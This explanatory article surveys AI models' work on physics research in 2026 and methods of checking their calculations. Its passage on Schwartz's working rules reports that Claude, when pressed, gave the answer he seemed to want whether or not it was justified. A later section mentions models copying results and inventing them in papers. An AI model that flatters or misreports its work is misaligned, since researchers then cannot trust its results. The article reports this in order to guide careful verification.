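where ω is the gluon's energy, Q is the total energy of the collision, and ψ is the gluon's angle from the plane. A gluon with 1 percent of the energy raises C by 0.015 if it leaves at a right angle to the plane, and by nothing if it stays in the plane. Claude found the mistake when Schwartz told it to start again from scratch. GPT solved the integral needed for the rest of the soft part, so the paper's statement that Claude performed all the calculations is not quite accurate.

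Claude did not know which checks to run on its own results, but it could run them quickly once Schwartz named them. One check was whether the final prediction is independent of an arbitrary energy scale that physicists use to separate the parts. It is independent only if a coefficient in the part for the three energetic particles equals the sum of the corresponding coefficients for the jets and the weak radiation. In the published formulas, the ln 3 terms in these coefficients are −2, −4 and +2 times the same factor, so they meet this condition because −2 = −4 + 2. Schwartz says that a student who did not know how to do such a check might need two weeks, while Claude took around five minutes. Each check exposed mistakes in the equations or the code.

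The version of the paper dated 7 January still contained some slips. Schwartz substitutes a formula for the suppression near the edge into the prediction, which should give a coefficient for the largest logarithm twice as big as the one in the next line. The smaller coefficient agrees with the 1997 result and with EVENT2, so the mistake is probably in the suppression formula and need not affect the final plot. The paper also gives the product of two jet directions as 3 in the main text and as 3/2 in an appendix. Comparing the final formula with a known result would not reveal such slips.

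### Time, tokens and drafts

The figures at the end of the account on Anthropic's website show how much work went into the paper:

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Claude sessions | 270 |
| Messages | 51,248 |
| Tokens read by Claude | about 27.5 million |
| Tokens written by Claude | about 8.6 million |
| Drafts | 110 |
| Processor time for simulations | about 40 hours |
| Schwartz's supervision | 50 to 60 hours |

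Claude wrote at least eight times as many tokens for this one paper as GPT-6 Astra later wrote for all 50 problems in Raju's test. Schwartz's supervision time averaged about four seconds per message, so he can't have read most of them carefully. He concentrated on the summaries, drafts and suspicious results.

Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI, or one to two years with a second-year student. Finishing in two weeks is roughly a tenfold improvement on his own time. But nobody repeated the project without AI for comparison, and it is unclear whether the 50 to 60 hours include his private calculations. A physicist who had not helped invent the method would probably have taken longer to notice that the theorem was wrong, or might have published it.

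### Working rules

Schwartz recommends keeping a file for each task, and the project supports this advice well. The files also helped him find errors. Before Claude wrote each new section, Schwartz told it to go through the task files one by one and check that the draft included their results. These checks often found formulas in the draft that did not match Claude's own notes.

He also recommends having another company's model check the work. Claude wrote out its calculations in much more detail than the paper needed, and GPT and Gemini reviewed them. The models caught many of each other's errors, but in a few cases all three missed the same terms. None could correctly apply a standard convention for removing infinities, which left an unwanted log(4π) in the result. A physicist can therefore start with the formulas the models disagree about, but still has to check the ones they agree on.

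Claude tended to stop looking after it found one error, so Schwartz repeated the request to check until it found nothing new. But he also noticed that if he pressed Claude for long enough, it would give the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it was justified. It seems safer to ask for a line-by-line derivation without revealing the expected result. His rule against pasting in his own calculations helped in the same way, because Claude could not copy his answer.

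Written instructions were less effective. In a permanent settings file, Schwartz told Claude to show each calculation or admit that it did not know, and never to skip a step with a phrase such as "this becomes". He found that such instructions helped a little, but not enough. Claude also kept returning to textbook conventions after he had made it write down different ones. Because this was a single project with no comparison, nobody can say how much each rule contributed, but Schwartz's ability to recognise a wrong formula was clearly essential.

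### After Opus 4.5

By March 2026, Schwartz was using language models in all his research and usually had four or five projects going at once. By October, that number had grown to 20. He had gone back to writing the papers himself, because he enjoys it and it helps him think. Most of his attempts at ambitious problems failed.

In *Claude-shaped science* (1 October 2026), Schwartz writes that newer models know more and make fewer mistakes. He had also stopped forcing Claude through problems picked in advance and started looking for ones that suited it. This led him to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Similar calculations occur in very different sciences, and Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of its results were correct but unremarkable until specialists in those fields steered the work towards questions they cared about.

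Newer models still seem to make some of the old mistakes. In Raju's test, Opus 5.5 copied starting conditions from a related paper, much as Opus 4.5 had borrowed part of its theorem. Zhang and colleagues found gaps in GPT-5.6 Sol's derivations, and Welleck found invented results in papers that agents wrote. Plain calculation errors seem much rarer now, judging by Astra's score, but Raju's problems were far shorter than Schwartz's project.

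Today's agents could find the finished paper if given Schwartz's original prompt, so a fairer test would use an unsolved problem of the same kind. One candidate suggested in the paper is a similar shoulder at D = 27/32 in the D-parameter, another measure of a collision's shape. Schwartz expects the same method to work there.

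## Known recipes and new formulas: research results that AI calculated

Schwartz's collider paper applied a method he had helped develop. Such a calculation is a recipe because a physicist can list its steps in advance, even if following them takes months. Other research needs a formula or construction that nobody has yet. It may not exist, and nobody can list the steps that lead to it.

AI models did both kinds of work in 2026. The table lists the five most prominent examples. In each case, the company that makes the model took part in the research or announced it.

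| Result | Published | Model | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-loop scattering amplitude | September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Known recipe |
| Coefficient for the Hawking–Page transition | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Known recipe |
| Amplitudes for gluons with one minus helicity | February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro and an internal OpenAI model | New formula |
| Limit on the lightest black hole in two dimensions | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | New formula |
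| The Standard Model on a lattice | October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | New construction |

### Nine loops for a few thousand dollars

In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a science writer who used to calculate scattering amplitudes for a living, challenged AI companies to solve an open problem from his old field, using no more computing than an ordinary academic could afford. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website, he explains that he wanted a problem that was hard because of the computing it needed, since nobody can tell how hard a new idea is to find until somebody finds it.

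One of the problems was the nine-loop amplitude for six particles in planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force. Its particles don't exist in nature, but its extra symmetries make so many terms cancel that physicists use it to try out new methods. Most amplitude calculations stop at two or three loops, according to 张's *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily. In this theory, Lance Dixon of Stanford University and his collaborators went from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023. Von Hippel co-wrote the papers on five, six and seven loops (新智元, *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题*, 2026).

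Dixon's group uses a method called the bootstrap instead of drawing diagrams and evaluating their integrals. The method starts from a list of all the functions that the answer could contain, each multiplied by an unknown number. The physicists then impose conditions that any sensible answer must meet. For example, the six-particle amplitude must reduce to the five-particle one when two of the particles fly in parallel. Each condition gives equations for the unknown numbers, and with enough conditions only one answer is left.

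As a small example, suppose the answer has the form f(x) = a + bx + cx². If f must stay the same when 1 − x replaces x, then c = −b. If f must be zero at x = 0, then a = 0. If the slope there is already known to be 1, then b = 1, and the answer is x − x².

Two physicists at Anthropic gave the real problem to Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Science, the company's system for researchers. They wrote a one-sentence prompt and afterwards only asked for a progress report every few hours. Claude worked for several days and did the calculation by two independent routes, which agreed on all of the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients. One part of the answer has 30 billion terms when written out in full. Dixon then verified the result independently, and Anthropic put the files online.

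Eight months earlier, Schwartz had to closely supervise a much smaller calculation. The models had improved since then, but the bootstrap also suits an agent working alone. A mistake tends to leave the equations without a solution, so the agent can tell something is wrong. The wrong factorization theorem in Schwartz's calculation produced no such sign.

Each route cost between 1,000 and 2,000 dollars. In *It Got to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026), a post on his blog, von Hippel adds that the language model accounted for at least 90 percent of the computing cost, so the algebra in a 1,500-dollar route cost at most 150 dollars. He had expected the algebra to need so much computing that somebody would first have to invent a new technique. It didn't, and any group able to write the code could have afforded to run it. Another group got most of the result at around the same time, with much less help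 from AI.

Von Hippel says the problem has "a clear recipe, honed and explained over multiple papers", though not an easy one. He contrasts the calculation's price with the 15 million dollars that OpenAI spent on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. He thinks the nine-loop result shows little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs, but a lot about what a theorist with 1,000 dollars to spare can now do.

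Anthropic paid von Hippel for the guest post, at about the rate he earns from journalism. He kept control of the message and signed no confidentiality agreement, but he has not seen Claude's logs. He points out that other scientists can use the same model, so they would soon discover any exaggeration. Dixon's verification is stronger evidence, because few people know this calculation better, but he and von Hippel are old collaborators, so they are not independent witnesses.

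Anthropic contacted Dixon only after Claude had finished. Von Hippel had expected the company to speak to him first, and has asked it to do so if it takes on any other problem from his list. A specialist can confirm that the company has understood the question and can plan how to verify the answer. The nine-loop answer happened to be easy to verify, but answers to other problems might not be. According to 新智元, Dixon said that most theorists around him had long accepted that language models would change physics some day, and for him that day was 1 September.

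### The order of a phase transition

Stephen Hawking and Don Page studied heat in a kind of curved space that keeps radiation from escaping. In 1983 they showed that such a space contains thin radiation below a certain temperature and that a black hole is the stable state above it, with an abrupt change between the two, like water boiling.

Maldacena's equivalence implies that the theory without gravity on the boundary of the space has a matching transition, in which bound particles separate. If the forces between these particles are strong, the gravity is simple and Hawking and Page's result applies. If the forces are weak, the gravity is too hard to calculate, but physicists can calculate directly on the boundary. They wanted to know whether the transition is still abrupt when the forces are weak.

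In 2003 Ofer Aharony and colleagues reduced that question to the sign of one number. Let u measure how far the particles have come apart, with u = 0 when they are bound. For small u the free energy, which the system makes as low as it can, is

F = mu² + bu⁴

where m falls as the temperature rises. If the quartic coefficient b is positive, the change is gradual. With b = 1 and m = −0.02, F is lowest at u = 0.1, and u grows smoothly from zero as m falls further.

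If b is negative, some higher term has to stop F from falling forever. An example is F = mu² − u⁴ + u⁶. As long as m is above 0.25, F is lowest at u = 0. At m = 0.25, F is equally low at about u = 0.71, and when m falls any further the system jumps there, so the transition is abrupt.

Finding b requires a three-loop calculation for hot particles on the surface of a sphere, where long sums replace ordinary integrals. Aharony and colleagues finished it in 2005 for a theory that contains only gluons. The theory with the best-understood gravitational counterpart has more kinds of particle and therefore many more diagrams. That calculation went undone for a long time, probably because it takes a lot of work and yields a single number.

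On 17 November 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had completed the calculation. Reed (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two black-hole problems*, also traces the calculation back to 2003. The coefficient had already appeared in a preprint dated 7 November, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026) notes that the preprint credits an internal Claude research model without giving a version.

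Both descriptions may be true, if the internal model later became Fable 5.2. But anyone repeating the work needs to know the version and the tools, as with the nine-loop calculation. A good check that doesn't need an AI company's help would be to remove the extra particles from the calculation and see whether it gives the 2005 result for gluons.

### A formula for amplitudes that should have been zero

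A gluon's helicity is plus or minus, depending on whether it spins clockwise or anticlockwise around its direction of motion. Physicists had long presumed that, at the lowest level of approximation, with no loops, an amplitude is zero if exactly one gluon has minus helicity and all the others have plus. The three-gluon case was a known exception.

Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, found a gap in the usual argument that these amplitudes are zero. Each gluon has a polarization, a direction in which its field oscillates. Physicists describe the polarizations using a reference direction, and they can usually choose one that makes all the polarizations perpendicular to one another. Each polarization can then contribute only by combining with a momentum, and the formula never contains enough momenta for all of them. But no such choice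 is available if the gluons are "half-collinear", meaning that for every pair, one of the two quantities describing the angle between them is zero and the other is not.

That cannot happen to real gluons in ordinary spacetime. It requires complex momenta or a space with two time dimensions, called Klein space, so the result doesn't predict anything for a collider. Theorists study such cases because they often reveal a structure that is hard to see in ordinary ones.

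Guevara and colleagues derived a rule for calculating these amplitudes one gluon at a time. The expressions grow quickly, from 1 term for three gluons to 2, 8 and 32 for four, five and six. They then looked at a special region, in which a single incoming gluon decays into all the others. There the 32 terms collapse into a product of four short factors. GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the formula for any number n of gluons:

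A = ½(s₂ + t₂) × ½(s₃ + t₃) × … × ½(sₙ₋₁ + tₙ₋₁)

Gluon 1 is incoming, and each outgoing gluon has an energy and a number z that describes its direction. Each sign s is +1 if the next gluon in the list has a lower z, and −1 if it has a higher one. Each sign t is +1 if the energy-weighted average z of the outgoing gluons so far is above the average for all of them, and −1 if it is below. A factor is zero when its two signs disagree, so the amplitude can only be 1, −1 or 0.

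Take four outgoing gluons with equal energies and z values of 5, 3, 2 and 0, which have an average of 2.5. The result depends on the order in which they are listed:

| Order of z values | Factors | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 5, 2, 3, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 3, 5 | −1, −1, −1 | −1 |

In the second row, 2 comes before 3, so s is −1. The average of 5 and 2 is 3.5, which is above 2.5, so t is +1 and the factor is zero. Reversing the order of the five gluons, including the incoming one, must flip the sign of every such amplitude. The first and last rows also pass this test.

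An internal OpenAI model then proved the formula, reportedly in 12 hours, and four physicists reportedly spent a week checking it. The short published proof shows that one group of terms always vanishes in this region, that the step-by-step rule then has only one contribution left, and that this contribution equals the formula. The physicists checked the solution by hand with a method from 1988 that is equivalent to adding up all the diagrams.

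They also tested the formula against several general laws. One describes what happens as a gluon's energy approaches zero. When this happens to the last gluon, the last factor in the formula is exactly the one the law requires, and the remaining factors are the formula for one gluon fewer. A wrong guess would be unlikely to have this property.

The physicists did much of the work. They asked about a case that textbooks treat as settled, found the loophole and derived the rule that defines the answer. The model's guess extended a pattern from four known cases, each a product with one more factor than the last. Someone who saw those four products side by side might well have guessed the fifth, though turning 32 terms into a product is much harder.

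OpenAI employs Lupsasca, and Kevin Weil signed the paper on behalf of the company. Andrew Strominger of Harvard did his part as OpenAI's guest. The other two physicists, at the Institute for Advanced Study and at Cambridge, list no company affiliation. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026), a later paper, accepts the result. It rederives the usual argument that such amplitudes are zero and cites the new ones as the half-collinear exception. Guevara and colleagues say that physicists do not yet understand the role of these amplitudes in the wider theory.

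### The lightest black hole in two dimensions

Anthropic's second result from November is an exact bound on the mass of the lightest black hole in a universe with two dimensions of space. Claude used the modular bootstrap, a method that, like the bootstrap for amplitudes, uses the conditions an answer must meet to limit what it can be.

The equivalent theory without gravity lives on a circle, the edge of the two-dimensional space. Let Δ be the energy of one of its states above empty space, and let c be a number that grows with the size of the universe compared with the scale of quantum gravity. At inverse temperature β, physicists add up all the states in the partition function:

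Z(β) = Σ e^(−β(Δ − c/12))

In statistical mechanics, the inverse temperature β behaves like the length of a second circle. Swapping the two circles must leave the partition function Z unchanged, so Z(β) = Z(4π²/β). This equation limits which energies are possible.

Write x for 2π(Δ − c/12), which makes x₀ = −πc/6 for empty space. The equation forces certain derivatives of Z to be zero at β = 2π. Combining the first and the third of them so that empty space drops out gives

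Σ x (x − x₀)(x + x₀ − 3) e^(−x) = 0

where the sum runs over all the other states. If every one of them had x greater than 3 − x₀, every term would be positive and the sum could not be zero. At least one state must therefore have x no greater than 3 − x₀. In terms of energy,

Δ ≤ c/6 + 0.48.

Simeon Hellerman published a bound like this in 2009. He first excluded states that are only ripples along the edge of the space, which changes 0.48 to 0.47. If the universe contains only gravity, the lightest remaining state is a black hole.

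Physicists expect black holes to begin at about c/12, half of Hellerman's limit. For c = 120, they should start at an energy of about 10, but the formula only guarantees one below 20.5. Using many more derivatives, physicists later lowered the limit for large c to about c/9.1, or roughly 13 in this example, but they calculated that figure by computer rather than deriving it from an exact formula.

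There are infinitely many combinations of derivatives, and each gives a valid bound. No list of steps leads to the best one, so finding an exact bound counts as a discovery even though the equation behind it is old. Mathematicians face a very similar problem in working out how densely spheres can fill a space. Maryna Viazovska solved it for eight dimensions in 2016 by finding the one function that gives the exact bound.

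Checking such a function is much easier than finding it, because a physicist only has to confirm that it has the right sign wherever the argument requires it. Specialists should therefore be able to judge this result quickly. For now, only the company has vouched for its importance. *Claude löst zwei offene Probleme zu Schwarzen Löchern* (Dobler, 2026), a report in a German web magazine, also attributes the claim that Claude has solved both problems to Anthropic.

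### Putting the Standard Model on a lattice

The Standard Model is the theory of the known particles and every force except gravity. Its predictions are extremely accurate, but physicists usually calculate them as a series of approximations, and nobody had a complete definition of the theory being approximated. For the strong force, physicists get a complete definition by putting that part of the theory on a lattice, so that computers can calculate with it directly.

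The weak force has been hard to treat this way because it acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles. On a lattice with spacing a, each component p of a massless particle's momentum enters the equations as sin(ap)/a. This is zero at p = 0, as it should be, but also at p = π/a. With two zeros in each of four dimensions, the equations describe 2⁴ = 16 particles instead of one.

Kenneth Wilson removed the fifteen unwanted copies by adding (1 − cos(ap))/a for each dimension. This term is zero at p = 0 and 2/a at p = π/a, so the copies become very heavy. But it also mixes left-handed and right-handed particles. By the end of the 1990s, other physicists had found a more elaborate equation, for "overlap fermions", that removes the copies without mixing the two kinds.

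But with overlap fermions, the meaning of "left-handed" depends on the force field at each point of the lattice. When the field changes, the set of allowed particle states changes too, and so does a phase, an angle that the theory does not fix. Similarly, if a traveller carries an arrow from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way round it, and back to the pole, the arrow comes back rotated by 90 degrees even if the traveller never turns it. For the lattice theory to make sense, someone has to choose the angle for every possible field so that all such rotations cancel. The choice must also vary smoothly with the field, depend very little on distant parts of the lattice, and respect the symmetry on which the forces are based.

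Martin Lüscher solved this problem for forces like electromagnetism. His solution requires that the cubes of the particles' charges add up to zero. The Standard Model has a charge of this type, called hypercharge, which meets this requirement. In units of one sixth, six of the fifteen left-handed particles in a generation have charge 1, three have −4, three have 2, two have −3 and one has 6. The cubes add up to 6 − 192 + 24 − 54 + 216 = 0.

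Lüscher's method, which shrinks the field gradually to zero, fails for the weak and strong forces because their field strength has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to the field and the other in proportion to its square. If the parts start at 1 and −1, the total strength is 0. Halving the field changes them to 0.5 and −0.25, so the strength grows to 0.25, which may exceed the limit within which the equations work.

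Craig (2026), in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, avoids shrinking the field. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who also has a position at OpenAI, worked on the problem with GPT-6 Astra. The construction has four main steps:

1. Reconstruct a smooth field from the values on the lattice, and read off its values on finer lattices, with a third of the original spacing, then a ninth, and so on.
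2. Compare the left-handed states on each lattice with those on the next finer one. Neighbouring lattices are similar enough for Craig to prove that one set of states changes smoothly into the other, which gives a correction for the difference between their rotations.
3. Add up all the corrections. If the rotations on successive lattices were 9, 3, 1 and so on down to zero, the differences would be 6, 2 and so on, and they would add up to 9, the rotation on the original lattice. The rotations do fall to zero, because the contributions of the different particles cancel.
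4. Show that the total also works for large loops of fields, which can go wrong even if every small loop is fine, and use it to fix the angle.

Craig first does this for SU(5), a larger theory that includes the Standard Model's forces. Its symmetry ties together all fifteen left-handed particles of a generation. The symmetry of the Standard Model's forces has four possible versions. Nobody knows which one describes nature, so Craig covers all four.

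The paper is well over a hundred pages long, and most of it consists of proofs that the corrections stay small and local, so a specialist has far more to read than for the gluon formula and no single number to compare. Craig calls the result a "candidate" definition of the Standard Model, which seems apt because a lattice theory also has to give the right physics as its spacing shrinks towards zero.

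Physicists in the field responded within weeks. *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (2026) credits Craig with overcoming the difficulties "with the aid of several new ideas" and presents its own approach. It adds that a physicist named Hsu published a construction based on the same key facts while its authors were writing. Close reading by competitors is better evidence than an announcement, but it does not replace a line-by-line check.

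### When a discovery becomes a recipe

Some of the steps in constructing a lattice Standard Model were already known. *The Standard Model on a finite bosonic lattice with continuum Weyl fermions* (2026), another construction from October, cites a series of papers from 1992 to 1995 on turning lattice fields into smooth ones, the operation Craig begins with. So a discovery can consist largely of known steps that nobody had put together in the right order, and a model trained on thirty years of papers is well placed to help combine them.

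Once somebody has published a new argument, others can reuse it. A month after the gluon paper, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (March 2026) extended that paper's result to gravitons, using the same argument to show where the amplitudes can differ from zero. Craig's paper likewise applies its SU(5) construction to other groups of forces.

Von Hippel suggests a rule of thumb that if a physicist cannot solve a problem, but thinks somebody with better programming skills or knowledge of another field could, AI can probably solve it. The rule fits the nine-loop calculation and the Hawking–Page coefficient well, but it fits the lattice construction less well because experts with all the relevant knowledge had tried for decades. It may therefore underestimate what a specialist and a model can do together.

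However, these five results don't show how often such attempts fail, because companies choose which problems to try and which results to announce. Schwartz and Sous, by contrast, both reported little success with ambitious problems.

Some new formulas come from outside the companies. At a conference in summer 2026, Zihan Zhou presented a general formula that he and Nima Arkani-Hamed had found with Claude's help. The formula is for a geometric object that describes water waves. The blog 4gravitons mentions it in half a sentence of a long conference report.

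## Checking a calculation that AI has done

A physicist can check an AI agent's formula in many ways, some taking seconds and others weeks. It makes sense to start with the quick checks, because a formula that fails one needs no further checking.

### Units, symmetries and known limits

Besides the series of corrections for a wide swing, the pendulum has an exact formula, which holds for any starting angle θ₀:

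T = 4√(L/g) K(k), with k = sin(θ₀/2)

K(k) = ∫ dφ / √(1 − k² sin²φ), where φ runs from 0 to π/2

The bob takes √(L/g) K(k) to get from its lowest point to its highest, which is a quarter of the full swing.

Suppose an agent returns 2√(g/L) K(k) for the period of a pendulum. K is a pure number and √(g/L) has units of 1/seconds, so this can't be a time. The agent then swaps g and L, which corrects the units. The formula also has the right symmetry. A swing that starts on the left must take as long as one that starts on the right, and changing the sign of the starting angle θ₀ changes only the sign of k, which appears squared. These two checks take seconds and catch quantities that are in the wrong place or raised to the wrong power, but they miss a wrong numerical factor, because a factor of 2 changes neither the units nor the symmetry.

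A case with a known answer can reveal a wrong numerical factor. As the pendulum's starting angle approaches zero, so does k, the square root in the integral approaches 1, and K approaches π/2. The agent's formula then gives π√(L/g), or 1.003 seconds for a 1-metre pendulum. The known result for narrow swings is 2π√(L/g), or 2.006 seconds, so the 2 at the front of the formula should be a 4. However, the error is exactly a factor of two, so the agent may have counted the trip one way as a swing.

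Someone who knows the subject can check a formula's limits in minutes, but a limit tests only the terms that survive in it. This is why Claude's simplified code in Schwartz's project passed a check. A new formula may also have no limit in which anyone knows the answer.

### Comparing the formula with numbers

Suppose the agent also writes out the series of corrections, but puts θ₀²/8 where θ₀²/16 should be. The units, the symmetry and the limit are all fine, because the wrong term vanishes at small angles. A simulation that follows the bob through small steps of time reveals the mistake:

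| Starting angle (degrees) | Simulation (seconds) | Agent's formula (seconds) | Error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.010 | 2.014 | 0.0038 |
| 20 | 2.021 | 2.037 | 0.0153 |
| 40 | 2.069 | 2.130 | 0.0611 |

The error quadruples each time the angle doubles, so the mistake must be in the θ₀² term. A physicist who tried only 5 degrees would have seen an error of one millisecond and might have blamed the simulation. It is therefore best to test a formula at several points far from the limit where it is known to work.

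A laptop runs this simulation in a moment, while Schwartz's simulations took about 40 hours of processor time. But this simulation starts from the same equation as the formula, so it can't show that the equation is wrong. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that software tools reduced calculation errors but not conceptual ones.

### A second agent

Another agent can repeat the calculation from the problem statement, without seeing the first answer. 虎嗅网's second article describes how Claude did this for the Hawking–Page transition. Claude organised copies of itself into a research group, which calculated every step independently and compared the results. The group found that the transition is still abrupt when the forces are weak.

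Copies of one model have learned the same things, so they will probably misread a convention in the same way. A model from another company is a better check, although Schwartz found terms that three companies' models had all missed. Calculating the result by two different methods, as was done for the nine-loop amplitude, is better still, because a mistake in one method is unlikely to produce the same wrong number in the other.

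Having a second agent redo the calculation roughly doubles the cost, which adds a few dollars for a problem like Raju's. However, two agents that agree may both have answered the wrong question.

### Expert reading

An expert can notice that a formula belongs to a different physical system, as Schwartz eventually did, or that a calculation doesn't address the question. No check that takes less effort catches these errors reliably.

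Experts are much worse at finding slips in long arguments. Quanta Magazine reports that AI has helped to find a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper claimed could not exist, and mathematicians now think the paper is wrong. AI-written papers have the same problem on a larger scale. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematicians' blog Xena, reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once in October 2026, and that three have since been retracted because of a sign error. Specialists would need years to read the whole set carefully.

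### Karch's old papers

Agents can also check people's work. Karch started sending his old papers to GPT-6 Astra, one a day, after one of his answers in Raju's test turned out to be wrong. "Pretty much every paper that I send it, it has something to say," he told Kagan-Kans.

虎嗅网's second article objects that AI models write defensively, so a model asked to find faults will always name some. If so, Karch would get the same result whether his papers were full of errors or free of them. Suppose that 20 of his 100 papers contain a mistake that matters and Astra objects to all 100. The chance that a given paper contains such a mistake is still 20 percent after Astra objects to it.

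Astra's objections in Raju's test were more informative mainly because Astra had already given a definite number that differed from the contributor's, so the contributor could recalculate and see who was right. This advantage has little to do with the model, and Karch can get closer to it by asking for a demonstration instead of an opinion. If Astra objects to an equation, it should supply values for which the two sides differ, using the paper's own conventions. A short program can then confirm or refute the claim. This requirement will filter out most vague complaints about rigour.

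A mathematician quoted on the link blog skybrian describes how an AI model found a fault in a document that another model had written. It proved that the argument was wrong, rather than just saying that it couldn't follow it. The mathematician had missed the fault, which was real but easy to fix because it was only in the description of a standard construction. In July 2026 the same mathematician received a 12-page AI-written counterexample and refused to read it until somebody translated it into a form that a computer could check. Four hours later, Claude Fable had done so.

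Another easy precaution is to ask a different model to calculate the disputed coefficient without mentioning that anyone disputes it. A physicist can also include, among the papers being checked, one with a planted wrong factor and one that other groups have confirmed, to see how often the model finds the planted error and how often it invents one. The last step is to check whether a confirmed error changes the result, which the errors that Claude found in Kahya's thesis did not.

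### Formal proof in Lean

The mathematician wanted a computer-checkable version in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A user writes a statement and its proof as code, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. This catches slips that experts miss.

The kernel could have faults of its own, and Lean's developers published a report on one in August 2026. De Moura (2026), the language's chief architect, stresses in the talk *Lean* that the kernel is small and that people can export a proof and check it independently. The company noze describes further precautions in its blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, including searching the code for "sorry", which marks a missing step in Lean, and for extra axioms, which are assumptions added without proof.

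AI has made formal proofs much faster to write. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra translated that proof into Lean and verified it in 17 hours. Anthropic reports that Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, and that people wrote only the one line stating the goal. Running the check can still take a lot of computing power. The Xena post reports that checking the 13 million lines for Fermat's theorem succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

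Lean suits only some of physicists' calculations. Anthropic's bound on the lightest black hole is an exact inequality, and 虎嗅网 reports that it passed Lean's check. But most calculations in physics drop small terms, and a formal proof would need a strict limit on the error each omission could cause.

The kernel also checks only that the proof establishes the statement in the code, so somebody has to check that this is the intended statement. This is harder than it seems. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. It is more dangerous to write a statement that is true but easier to prove than the intended one. The result is what noze calls "a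 theorem that is true and off target", and no error message reveals the mistake.

Around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October release have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. Fermat's theorem fits on one line because everybody agrees what a whole number is. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions before it can be stated. In *New Member*, a post on a forum for Lean users, Washburn (2025) presented 9,250 lines of Lean as a proof about the theory of the strong force, with no missing steps or added axioms. The definitions came from a framework Washburn had invented. Lean could confirm that the conclusion followed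 from them, but not that they described the strong force.

### What it means for Yang–Mills theory to exist

Washburn was attempting one of the most famous problems in mathematical physics. In 1954 Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that turned out to describe electromagnetism and both nuclear forces. Physicists use approximations to work with it, such as loop corrections or a lattice with a small spacing. Von Hippel explains in 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* that nobody had proved an exact theory lay behind the approximations.

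An engineer who needs the square root of 2, for example, can use 1.4, 1.41 or 1.414 without asking whether any number has a square of exactly 2. A mathematician has to prove that the sequence 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, … converges to a number, and then that the square of that number is 2.

The Clay Mathematics Institute made Yang–Mills theory one of its seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for a solution. Jaffe and Witten, in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official description, set these requirements for a theory in ordinary four-dimensional spacetime:

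- It must obey the standard axioms for quantum fields. For instance, energy is never negative, there is a single state of lowest energy (the vacuum), and events that no light signal can connect are independent.
- At short distances it must match what physicists already calculate, including asymptotic freedom, which means that the force gets weaker as particles get closer together.
- It must have a mass gap, a minimum energy above zero that every disturbance of the vacuum has.

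Existence covers the first two. The mass gap is a separate puzzle, because gluons have no mass but should appear only in clumps called glueballs, which have mass.

When Jaffe and Witten wrote the description, nobody knew of a four-dimensional theory with interacting particles that satisfied the axioms. Mathematicians had constructed examples only in simpler settings, such as two or three dimensions.

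Physicists nevertheless took existence for granted. Quantum chromodynamics, the version of the theory that includes quarks, has had many experimental successes, and computer simulations since the late 1970s have strongly supported the mass gap. Few people worked on a proof, because most physicists didn't know enough mathematics and most mathematicians didn't know enough physics. Von Hippel adds that the problem seemed too hard and not urgent enough to build a career on.

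### OpenAI's proof and the committee

In late October 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, the version with gluons but no quarks. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) reports that the company also claimed proofs for quantum chromodynamics and for a larger theory that describes the Standard Model at very short distances.

OpenAI did not publish the 1,147-page written proof at first. It approached David Gross of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering asymptotic freedom. Gross formed a committee with four others. Arthur Jaffe had co-written the official problem and spent much of his career on mathematically exact field theories. Michael Douglas had followed progress on the problem for twenty years. Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov are physicists known more generally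 for their mathematical skill.

The committee withheld the proof while checking it, which annoyed many mathematicians. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence wanted it released immediately so that everyone would have a fair chance to understand and use it. Von Hippel thought there was some reason to wait, since OpenAI's earlier AI-written papers were hard to read, but suggested publishing the Lean version immediately. The committee was already preparing to do so. On 3 November, its members wrote that they were comparing the definitions and statements in the code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Two days later, Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the 1,147-page proof would not be released yet.

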